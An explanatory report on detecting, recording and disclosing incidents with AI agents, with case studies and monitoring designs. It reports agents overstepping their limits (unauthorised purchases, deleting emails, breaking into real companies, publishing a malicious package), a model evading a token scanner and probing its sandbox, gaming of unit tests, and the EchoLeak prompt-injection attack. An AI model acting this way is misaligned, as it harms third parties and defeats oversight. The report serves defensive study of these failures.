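# Detecting incidents with deployed AI agents, and disclosure rules for open-weight and closed models

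## What an agent incident is and who is able to see it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code environment or somebody's online account. An agent incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of such a system leads to harm, for example when an agent spends money without permission, deletes files or breaks into a stranger's computer. Detecting incidents means finding them in the agent's records or noticing their effects in the world. Attribution means establishing which model, agent and operator caused the event, and disclosure means telling somebody else about it. All of this depends on who holds the records, which depends a good deal on whether the agent's model runs only on its developer's computers or anyone can download it.

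A small example of an agent incident occurred in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tried Operator, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks on the web. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. To search, it needed his logins for grocery delivery services. He wanted a price, but in under ten minutes Operator had bought the eggs and paid a person to deliver them. The purchase cost $31.43 and is recorded as *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. OpenAI's stated safeguard was that the user confirms every purchase. The company told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

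Operator is built around a model, the trained program that takes in text and images and produces the next action. The scaffold is the surrounding software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. Some sources define scaffolding more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the tools themselves, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) includes any method of structuring calls to an AI system so that it can pursue goals, such as extra prompts and planning routines. The narrower sense is more useful for incidents, because a tool often belongs to another organisation, such as a grocery service or a bank, that keeps separate records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes working with "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. Operator was supposed to have a little oversight,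 in the form of one question before payment. OpenAI's promised repairs included better detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask, which suggests that the safeguard depended partly on the model's judgement and not only on a hard stop in the scaffold.

A trace is the ordered record of one such run. Here it contains Fowler's request, the pages the agent loaded, its clicks, the order confirmation and the final message. For many models, the trace also includes text the model writes while working towards an action, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A monitor reads traces and raises alerts. It can be a fixed rule, a statistical test or another AI model. A crude rule would have caught the egg purchase by raising an alert whenever a payment goes through and the trace contains no confirmation from the user.

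OpenAI was the developer in this case, the organisation that trained the model. Fowler was the deployer, the person who put the agent to work, and also the affected party, since he paid. In the more serious cases, the affected party usually has no dealings with the developer or the deployer.

### Incidents, near misses, misalignment and vulnerabilities

The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, on their wording, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

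- injury or harm to the health of a person or of groups of people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The OECD kept both definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which bases a reporting scheme on them.

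Even a small harm can count as an incident. Perset and Aranda class financial loss as harm to property, so an agent's purchase of an overpriced carton of eggs qualifies. They also count misuse and interactions between several agents. They reserve the term "serious AI incident" for events such as deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and the laws that require companies to report incidents use narrower definitions. The general definition depends on harm rather than permission, so if an agent enters a stranger's server, looks around and leaves without breaking anything, that may count only as a hazard, though the server's owner would probably call it an incident.

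Four words that people often use interchangeably come apart on inspection. Take first an undoubted incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email, and it deleted hundreds of messages against her instructions. She tried several times to stop it remotely and in the end had to go to the machine. The OECD's monitoring site classed the event as an incident in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), on the ground that the harm was real and followed from the malfunction. (An AI system wrote that assessment, and it does not stand as the OECD's official view.)

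If Yue had reached the machine before the first deletion, the same malfunction would have been a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Aviation and other safety-critical industries record near misses as well as accidents because the same cause can lead to either, depending on timing.

Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or the user intended or authorised, whether or not it harms anyone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI agent that, during an evaluation, planned in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping the unit tests, the small checks that show whether code works. This harmed nobody outside the evaluation. Harm can also occur without misalignment, for example when an outdated software library ruins a task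 even though the model did just what the user asked.

Finally, a vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the model reveal confidential data when it took in the email, without the user clicking on anything. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers, like newspapers, can use these terms loosely. Ezell and colleagues call EchoLeak a vulnerability in their text but an "incident" in the heading above it.

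### Why one bad answer is the wrong unit

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the question and answer contain most of what an investigator needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents. It contrasts a chatbot's single input-output pair with an agent incident, which unfolds across reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and changes the agent makes to its environment.

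Yue's inbox is a good illustration. She had told the agent to look through the messages and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and, by her account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses the record of a long run so that the model can still process it. She said her instruction was lost in compaction, before the deletions began. Somebody who looked only at the deletions would have seen ordinary email commands from an agent with permission to handle email, and would have missed the earlier loss of the instruction. This diagnosis is Yue's own. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings, and said she had not worked out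 whether she had missed one.

Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from accident investigation and sort the links into three groups. System factors are what the makers fixed in advance, such as training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered in a particular run. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. In Yue's case, compaction that can drop a safety instruction was a system factor, the size of the inbox was a contextual factor, and deleting emails without permission was the cognitive error. This sorting is useful because different people can fix different links. Only whoever maintains the scaffold can change how compaction works, but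 any user can deny an agent permission to delete.

Testing before release will not expose every such chain. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent combines tools, data sources and other agents while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have occurred in testing. Asking the model the same question again may well produce nothing unusual.

### Closed models, open weights and who can do what

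A model's weights are the large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with hosts it has chosen, and everyone else uses the model as a service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

Developers also differ in whether they release the training data and code, and in how far the licence restricts users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to calling most open-weight models "open source", because the releases leave out data or code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, go further and divide openness into data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure, each with its own scale. For incidents, the weights matter most, since anyone who has them can run the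 model unseen. Published data and code give investigators something to examine when they suspect that training caused an incident. The licence offers limited protection because users may ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, despite a licence that expressly forbade it.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but cannot recall weights that others have copied. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field, and add that after release the developer can no longer observe use, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself and so has no competitive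 interest in overstating their risks.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own machines: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that somebody downloads. The powers depend on running the model rather than having trained it, so a host, meaning a company that runs a model on its own machines for other people, should have nearly all of them over its own copy, even when the model is open-weight and the developer has no relationship with the host. There are therefore three arrangements: the developer runs the model, a host runs it for others, or users run downloaded copies themselves.

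| | Closed model, run by its developer | Open-weight model, run by a host | Open-weight model on the deployer's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the traces | The developer, for whatever passes through the model, if it keeps logs; the deployer, for its own scaffold and tools | The host, if it keeps logs; the deployer, for its own scaffold and tools; not the developer | The deployer alone |
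| Who can stop the agent | The deployer, by ending the run; the developer, by refusing further calls to the model | The deployer, by ending the run; the host, by refusing further calls | The deployer alone |
| Who can change the model | The developer, for all users at once | The host, for its own customers; the developer can only publish a new version | The deployer; the developer can only publish a new version |
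| Who can withdraw access | The developer | The host, from its own service; the customer can go to another host or download the weights | Nobody |

A developer may see less of an incident than the left-hand column implies. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default, which leaves the developer no record to review. Even with full logs, a developer sees the text and images that reach the model, and these can omit important context. For example, a browser agent's log may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. The scaffold may also run on the deployer's machine while the model runs elsewhere. A deployer who is away from that machine may then be unable to end the run, roughly as happened to Yue.

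Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones need so much computing power and skill that Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Most people who want such a model will presumably rent it from a host. The copy in use may still differ from the one the developer tested, because even harmless fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken a model's safeguards, and a developer's fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

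The table does not include affected parties. They can read their own server logs and bank statements and block an account or an address, but they cannot see the trace or access the model. Services that an agent uses as tools are in the same position. The grocery company, for example, had a record of an order for eggs but no reason to suspect a problem.

Incidents from training and testing should be counted alongside those from finished products. The OECD definition covers development as well as use, and agents have made this matter in practice. According to OpenAI, the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, began in cybersecurity evaluations of models under reduced safeguards. To the owner of the affected system, a test run looks the same as a commercial one. Conditions for detection are rarely better than in internal testing, where the developer is also the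 deployer and so holds the entire trace and every means of stopping the agent. Incidents that go unnoticed there are likely to go unnoticed in other arrangements as well.

### What people mean by disclosure

"Disclosure" can refer to at least three kinds of document. An incident report describes what an agent did, to whom, and what its operators did about it. A vulnerability report describes a weakness, ideally before anybody has used it. The custom for these is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw and then tells the public after an agreed delay, since publishing early would give attackers the method. Model documentation, often called a "model card" or "system card", describes how the developer built and tested the model, and normally appears at release, before any incident. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to link to this documentation,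 but a company can publish one kind of document in detail and withhold another. The developer of an open-weight model can write as thorough a system card as any other developer and can receive vulnerability reports, but it often can't report on an incident because it never saw the run.

The audiences also differ. Authorities can compare cases across companies and may be able to demand more detail. Affected parties need to know soon, in terms they can act on, because they have passwords to change and data to restore. The public includes other deployers of the same model and researchers who look for patterns. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the choice of who submits and receives reports as a design decision separate from whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous.

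Reporting practices from computer security only partly fit agent incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that conventional security reporting assumes an outside attacker and a victim who operates the system under attack. When an agent itself does the damage, the operator may be unharmed, and the victim may be an outsider who doesn't yet know about it. The operator also cannot simply send everyone the agent's trace, because it may contain users' private messages and other people's data. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose including redacted logs in the report and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask.

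## What to record so that an incident can be reconstructed

Much of what an investigator needs to explain an agent's behaviour, such as the text the model read just before a bad action, is lost when the run ends unless the scaffold saves it. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to decide what to save before knowing what will go wrong. Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records would help to confirm or rule out each one.

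### Which records test which causes

The scaffold and the system prompt are the easiest system factors in their framework to check. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives by default in every run. An investigator can read the system prompt and compare the input and output of each part of the scaffold. In the case of Yue's deleted emails, if the scaffold had saved the text before and after compaction, anyone could check whether her instruction was lost at that step.

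An incident caused by training is harder to reconstruct because no single trace contains the cause. The useful record is a change log that lists what the developer altered in each version. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone did harm in combination. Forming or testing that hypothesis requires a list of the changes.

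To examine contextual factors, an investigator needs the user's request, the outside material the model read and the details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history and gives personal advice. When the order system has received too many requests, it sometimes rejects the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only the answers would probably blame the model, but the tool's error messages would point to the request limit.

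To reconstruct a cognitive error, investigators need the agent's reasoning trace and a record of the actions that followed it. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook an existing payment route (an error of observation) or fail to grasp that subscribers have to pay monthly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision), or leave out the code that handles failed payments (action). The finished code would contain all these faults, but it would not show whether the agent never saw the existing route or saw it and ignored it. The reasoning trace might show which of these happened.

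A reasoning trace is imperfect evidence, however. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning did not match the process that produced its answer. They also cite an OpenAI experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. An investigator should check the trace against the tool calls, and give it less weight if the developer has trained the model on how its reasoning looks.

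### What goes into the report and what stays in storage

Ezell and colleagues apply their split between reported and retained material to three classes of record.

| Class of record | Causes it mainly helps to test | In the report by default | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three | Redacted logs, or the non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and scaffold component, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
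| System documentation and access | System factors | Exact model and system version; link to the public model or system card; non-sensitive settings | Training methods, evaluation results and change logs; in severe cases, access to the scaffold's code or to the model |
| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements; what user data it collects | Each call and its result; how the agent got access; errors; the tool's state before, during and after |

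Whether a detail belongs in every report depends mostly on how sensitive it is. A model's version number, for example, should always be included because it reveals little sensitive information and lets others group incidents with the same cause.

The settings in the middle row matter for re-running the incident. They include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the random seed, the number from which the software generates that randomness. With the same model version, settings and inputs, an investigator can try to reproduce the failure and then change one thing at a time. This will not always work, because agents also depend on websites and other services that may have changed since the incident, so a failed re-run is weak evidence that the original event didn't happen.

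The state of the agent's tools before a run is easy to leave out of the record. In Fowler's egg purchase, a copy of the shopping basket and payment settings from before the run would show what Operator added and what was already there. Some of this information may exist only on the user's side. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer it, much as software asks permission to send a crash report.

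### Extra fields for security incidents

If somebody attacked the agent, the investigator also has to find where the attack entered. Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of fields to record for this purpose. It overlaps heavily with the list above but adds several fields. They call their scheme preliminary, and it rests on expert judgement.

The first addition is a log of every read from and write to the agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep from one run to the next. An attacker can plant an instruction there that causes harm in a much later session, and the trace of the harmful run may show only that the agent consulted its notes. Investigators can use the log of writes to find the session in which the note was added. For the same reason, the list includes provenance, the source and version of all outside data. Pustozerova and colleagues want a full copy of any source that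 has no version number or that the agent can edit.

They also ask for a description of both the agent's theoretical autonomy, which is what its design allows, and its effective autonomy, which is what it exercised during the incident. If a log recorded only Operator's design setting, a reader could wrongly conclude that Fowler had approved the egg purchase.

The log should also record the identity behind each tool call, since an agent may act with its user's account and permissions or with a separate account. If the agent opens a payroll file, the investigator needs to know whether an administrator had given that account too much access or whether the agent bypassed the controls. The log should also contain the delegation chain, from the person or agent that first set the task through each person or agent that passed it on. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens, the strings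 of characters that prove to a service that the caller has permission. Anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them, so it seems wiser to store an identifier for each token instead.

When several agents work together, the list also includes the messages between them and which agents ran, because a coordinating agent often chooses its helpers during the run. The combination may cause harm even if each component works as its maker intended.

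In an invented example, the entry for one tool call might show that agent B sent an email at 14:02 from a sales employee's account. The employee had set the task at 13:40, and agent A had passed it to agent B. Shortly before sending the email, agent B had read a web page from an outside address, and the log holds a copy of that page. The design required human approval for emails to outsiders, but nobody had given it. This entry would give an investigator at least three leads: the web page, the message from agent A and the failed approval step.

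When agents run on different machines, the machines' clocks may be out of sync, so that a reply appears to come before the question. A browser agent's log may also record only a click at a certain point on the screen, when the investigator needs to know that the click was on "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues treat translating recorded clicks into actions such as "approve" as an open research question.

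### EchoLeak and what its public record leaves open

EchoLeak shows how far an outsider can get without these records. The flaw let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. The security researchers at Aim Labs who found it contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finalised the patch in May and the researchers published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

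*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the one-sentence official description, which is that command injection in Copilot allows an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers.

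Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to the case using public information. One system factor they identify is that the scaffold failed to block the incoming malicious email or the outgoing confidential data. Microsoft had a classifier for prompt injections, and *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded it. Logs of the inputs and outputs of the classifier and the other filters would show what each missed.

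The contextual factor was a malicious message in an inbox that Copilot could read. Outsiders know that one such message worked but know little about which others would have. Records of the ingested email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs would help them find out.

The cognitive error has two possible explanations. The model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request, or it may have recognised that they didn't come from the user and complied anyway. The public record doesn't show which happened because it lacks the model's reasoning trace, if the model wrote one. The distinction matters because marking the user's text more clearly might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

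Without the change log, outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft's patch removed the cause or only blocked the demonstrated route. In a 2026 advisory on another Copilot flaw, Microsoft again describes a command injection that discloses information over a network, and says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that users don't need to do anything. The two notices don't give enough detail to tell whether the flaws share a cause.

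Customers have some records of their own. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit log includes the files and emails Copilot accessed, their sensitivity labels, the agent and model versions, and a flag for any resource in which the system detected an injection. The log identifies prompts and responses by number. *Copilot Retention, Auditing and eDiscovery* (Cotton, 2025) explains that their text is stored in hidden folders in users' mailboxes. Microsoft does not list a reasoning trace among the log's fields.

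The injection flag would probably not have helped with EchoLeak, since the attack evaded the classifier. The list of accessed files looks more promising, because a customer could search it for requests where Copilot read both an email from outside the company and a confidential document.

That list was not always complete. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, the cybersecurity company Pistachio describes finding on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the audit log showed no access to the file. Microsoft has since fixed this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and found the document correctly logged. This was one test with one prompt, and the fix cannot fill in records that were already missing. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot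 Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that Microsoft did not notify customers, so they did not know their old logs might be incomplete. If the gap already existed before EchoLeak was fixed, a clean audit log from that period is weak evidence that EchoLeak was not exploited.

A leak may leave no trace on the customer's machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The service sent the request that carried the data out, so the user's browser and the company's computers might have no record of it. An investigation may then depend entirely on the records the developer kept.

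### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. In the European Commission's text, *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, have a parallel duty. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, which excludes, for example, the logs of an open-weight model running on a stranger's machine.

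These rules do not yet apply. They start for providers on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the text of *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says smaller deployers are likely to lack proof of log retention, among other things. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They add that the six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps.

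Developers' default retention periods can be much shorter. In May 2025, when Ezell and colleagues checked, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Microsoft offers its customers audit logs for other companies' AI applications and keeps them for 180 days. That is slightly less than six calendar months, so a deployer with a high-risk system could not rely on these logs alone. Customers also have to switch the logging on and pay by the number of records.

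Suppose a company first heard of the EchoLeak flaw on 11 June 2025. With 30 days of logs, it could look back to 12 May, when Microsoft may already have finished the patch. With 180 days, it could look back to 13 December 2024, a few weeks before the researchers contacted Microsoft. Neither log would cover an attack in autumn 2024.

Companies have good reasons not to keep everything for years. Storage costs money, and under European data-protection law, companies should hold no more personal data than they need. A large store of private conversations is also a target for thieves. Office 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, adds that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, even briefly, while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file.

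Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, which the developer would extend if an investigation is needed. The default would be longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can spend money from a user's account. This seems sensible, but the extension only helps if somebody notices the problem before the default period ends. Thirty days, for example, is short for a slow attack. The deployer also has to choose the period before the agent starts work. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that organisations without a policy at launch may lose data that a later security investigation needs.

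Incidents are hardest to reconstruct under zero-retention contracts, where the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but argue that strict approval of customers could at least reduce misuse. It would do less to prevent prompt injection, since a trustworthy customer can still receive a malicious email. These contracts bind only the developer, so the customer can still log whatever passes through its own scaffold, and has more reason than most customers to do so.

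### Making changes to the log visible

An agent that can write to its own log may be able to alter it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs to hide malicious activity if someone has programmed or compromised them to do so. They want the model's full context stored in a tamper-proof format. Changes are easier to detect than to prevent entirely, and a hash chain is a common way to detect them.

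A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint. Here is a toy version with three entries, each represented by a number. For each entry, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, we use 0 as the previous fingerprint.

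| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Read email 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Open file 87 | 31 × 412 + 87 = 12,859 | 859 |
| Send message 530 | 31 × 859 + 530 = 27,159 | 159 |

If somebody changes the second entry to "open file 88", its fingerprint becomes 860, and the third entry's becomes 190 instead of 159. Deleting the second entry would make the last fingerprint 302. Anyone who knows that the chain should end in 159 can see that the log has changed.

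The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing the second entry to 88 and the third to 499 brings the final fingerprint back to 159. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different set of entries with the same fingerprint.

Even with a good function, an intruder who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate every fingerprint. The operator therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. This also reveals whether an intruder has cut off the end of the log, because the shortened chain would end with the fingerprint 859 while the other machine holds 159. Entries added after the last fingerprint was sent are not protected, so the operator should send fingerprints often.

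The operator can keep a chain and still delete private data on time. If the chain uses a fingerprint of each entry's text instead of the text itself, the operator can delete the text after six months and keep the fingerprints. Anyone could still guess a short entry, such as a name, by calculating the fingerprints of likely names and comparing them with the stored one. To prevent this, the operator can add a random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text.

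A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. The incomplete Copilot records would have passed every hash-chain check. To find such a gap, somebody has to compare the agent's log with a separate one, such as the file server's list of who opened which file.

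## Finding incidents in an agent's own records

A complete log helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic had the transcript of a January 2026 break-in by one of its Claude models for about seven months before anyone at the company noticed the break-in. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so monitors read most of it and pick out a small share of traces for people to examine. The break-ins Anthropic found in its own records in 2026 are good test cases for monitoring, because the company later checked which monitors would have caught them.

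### Anthropic's search through old evaluations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

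All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
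- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and had no connection to the exercise.

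Anthropic found these incidents within a day of starting the review, but it missed another because its search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic reported the oversight in September. In one of the runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read somebody's personal information.

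The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which left 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious. This result is fairly reassuring, although it relies on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

Until July, nobody read most of these transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If reviewers read a random 10% of runs, they have a 10% chance of reading the one with the PyPI upload and about a 34% chance of reading at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

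OpenAI had a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments, including coding agents, and on its most advanced training runs, but did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The most basic weakness at both companies was that some runs were not monitored at all, which a better monitor would not have fixed.

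### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens and can refuse it, and an offline monitor reads the trace afterwards. In the PyPI incident, an offline monitor that ran the next morning would have helped Anthropic investigate, but by then 15 systems had installed the package.

A monitor that blocks actions has to decide quickly, using only the trace so far, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. An offline monitor can use the whole trace and a slower, more capable model.

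Anthropic now uses two systems that block an agent's actions. Its new blocking classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead denies the action, gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. After three denials in a row, it asks the user what to do.

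Anthropic tested this milder approach by restarting the incident runs from the points where auto mode would have stepped in. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and auto mode blocked it again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have largely stopped Mythos 5, but ran only a few of these tests.

Blocking can also backfire during training, because a model may learn to avoid the monitor rather than to stay within its limits. For this reason, Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments.

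### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule about what an agent may do, such as which addresses it may contact or which files it may open. Checking a rule takes almost no time or computing power. The machines in Anthropic's evaluations were never supposed to contact the public internet, so any connection to a public address was a reason to stop the run, whatever the model had written about it. A single rule against such connections would have helped a great deal.

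Detection rules miss behavior that their writers did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because the attempt contained an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and had its program join them while running, so the complete token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

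The same model was once told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, so that it could post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. A rule may therefore have held for years only because no model was persistent enough to get around it.

### Statistical baselines

A statistical monitor compares each run with a record of normal behaviour. If an agent usually contacts between 3 and 10 addresses per run, a run that contacts 9,000, as Anthropic's research model did, would stand out even if nobody had written a rule about scanning. Counting addresses takes little more computation than checking a rule, and the monitor can do it while the agent works. It needs a good number of past runs to establish what is normal.

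The PyPI upload would be harder to catch this way, because opening an email account, registering on a website and uploading a small package can involve few addresses and little data. A baseline that also tracked types of action might flag the registration if the agent had never registered an account before, but it would also flag every new action an agent took for a good reason.

The baseline also depends on the runs used to build it. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, so none stands out from the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly published figures for monitors built on AI models, so it is hard to judge how well simple baselines work on agents.

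### Models that read the trace

A monitoring model can judge things that are hard to express as a rule or a count, such as whether deleting a file was a reasonable part of the task. This takes more compute because the model has to process much of what the agent reads and writes.

OpenAI reduces the cost of monitoring by doing it in stages. Small classifiers inspect the agent's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. Running classifiers of this kind requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

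OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing this covers. If the monitored runs used half of that total, for example, the overall increase would be 10%.

In August 2026, the system covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covered all tool use inside the company by the more capable GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a parallel system monitors all tool use by the version of Astra released to customers.

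Anthropic has published more about what its monitors catch. It ran several of them on the transcripts of the three incidents it announced in July.

| Monitor | Mythos 5: malicious package | Opus 4.7: company with the target's name | Research model: 9,000 targets scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which block customers' hacking requests | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
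| Claude Code auto mode, which blocks single actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
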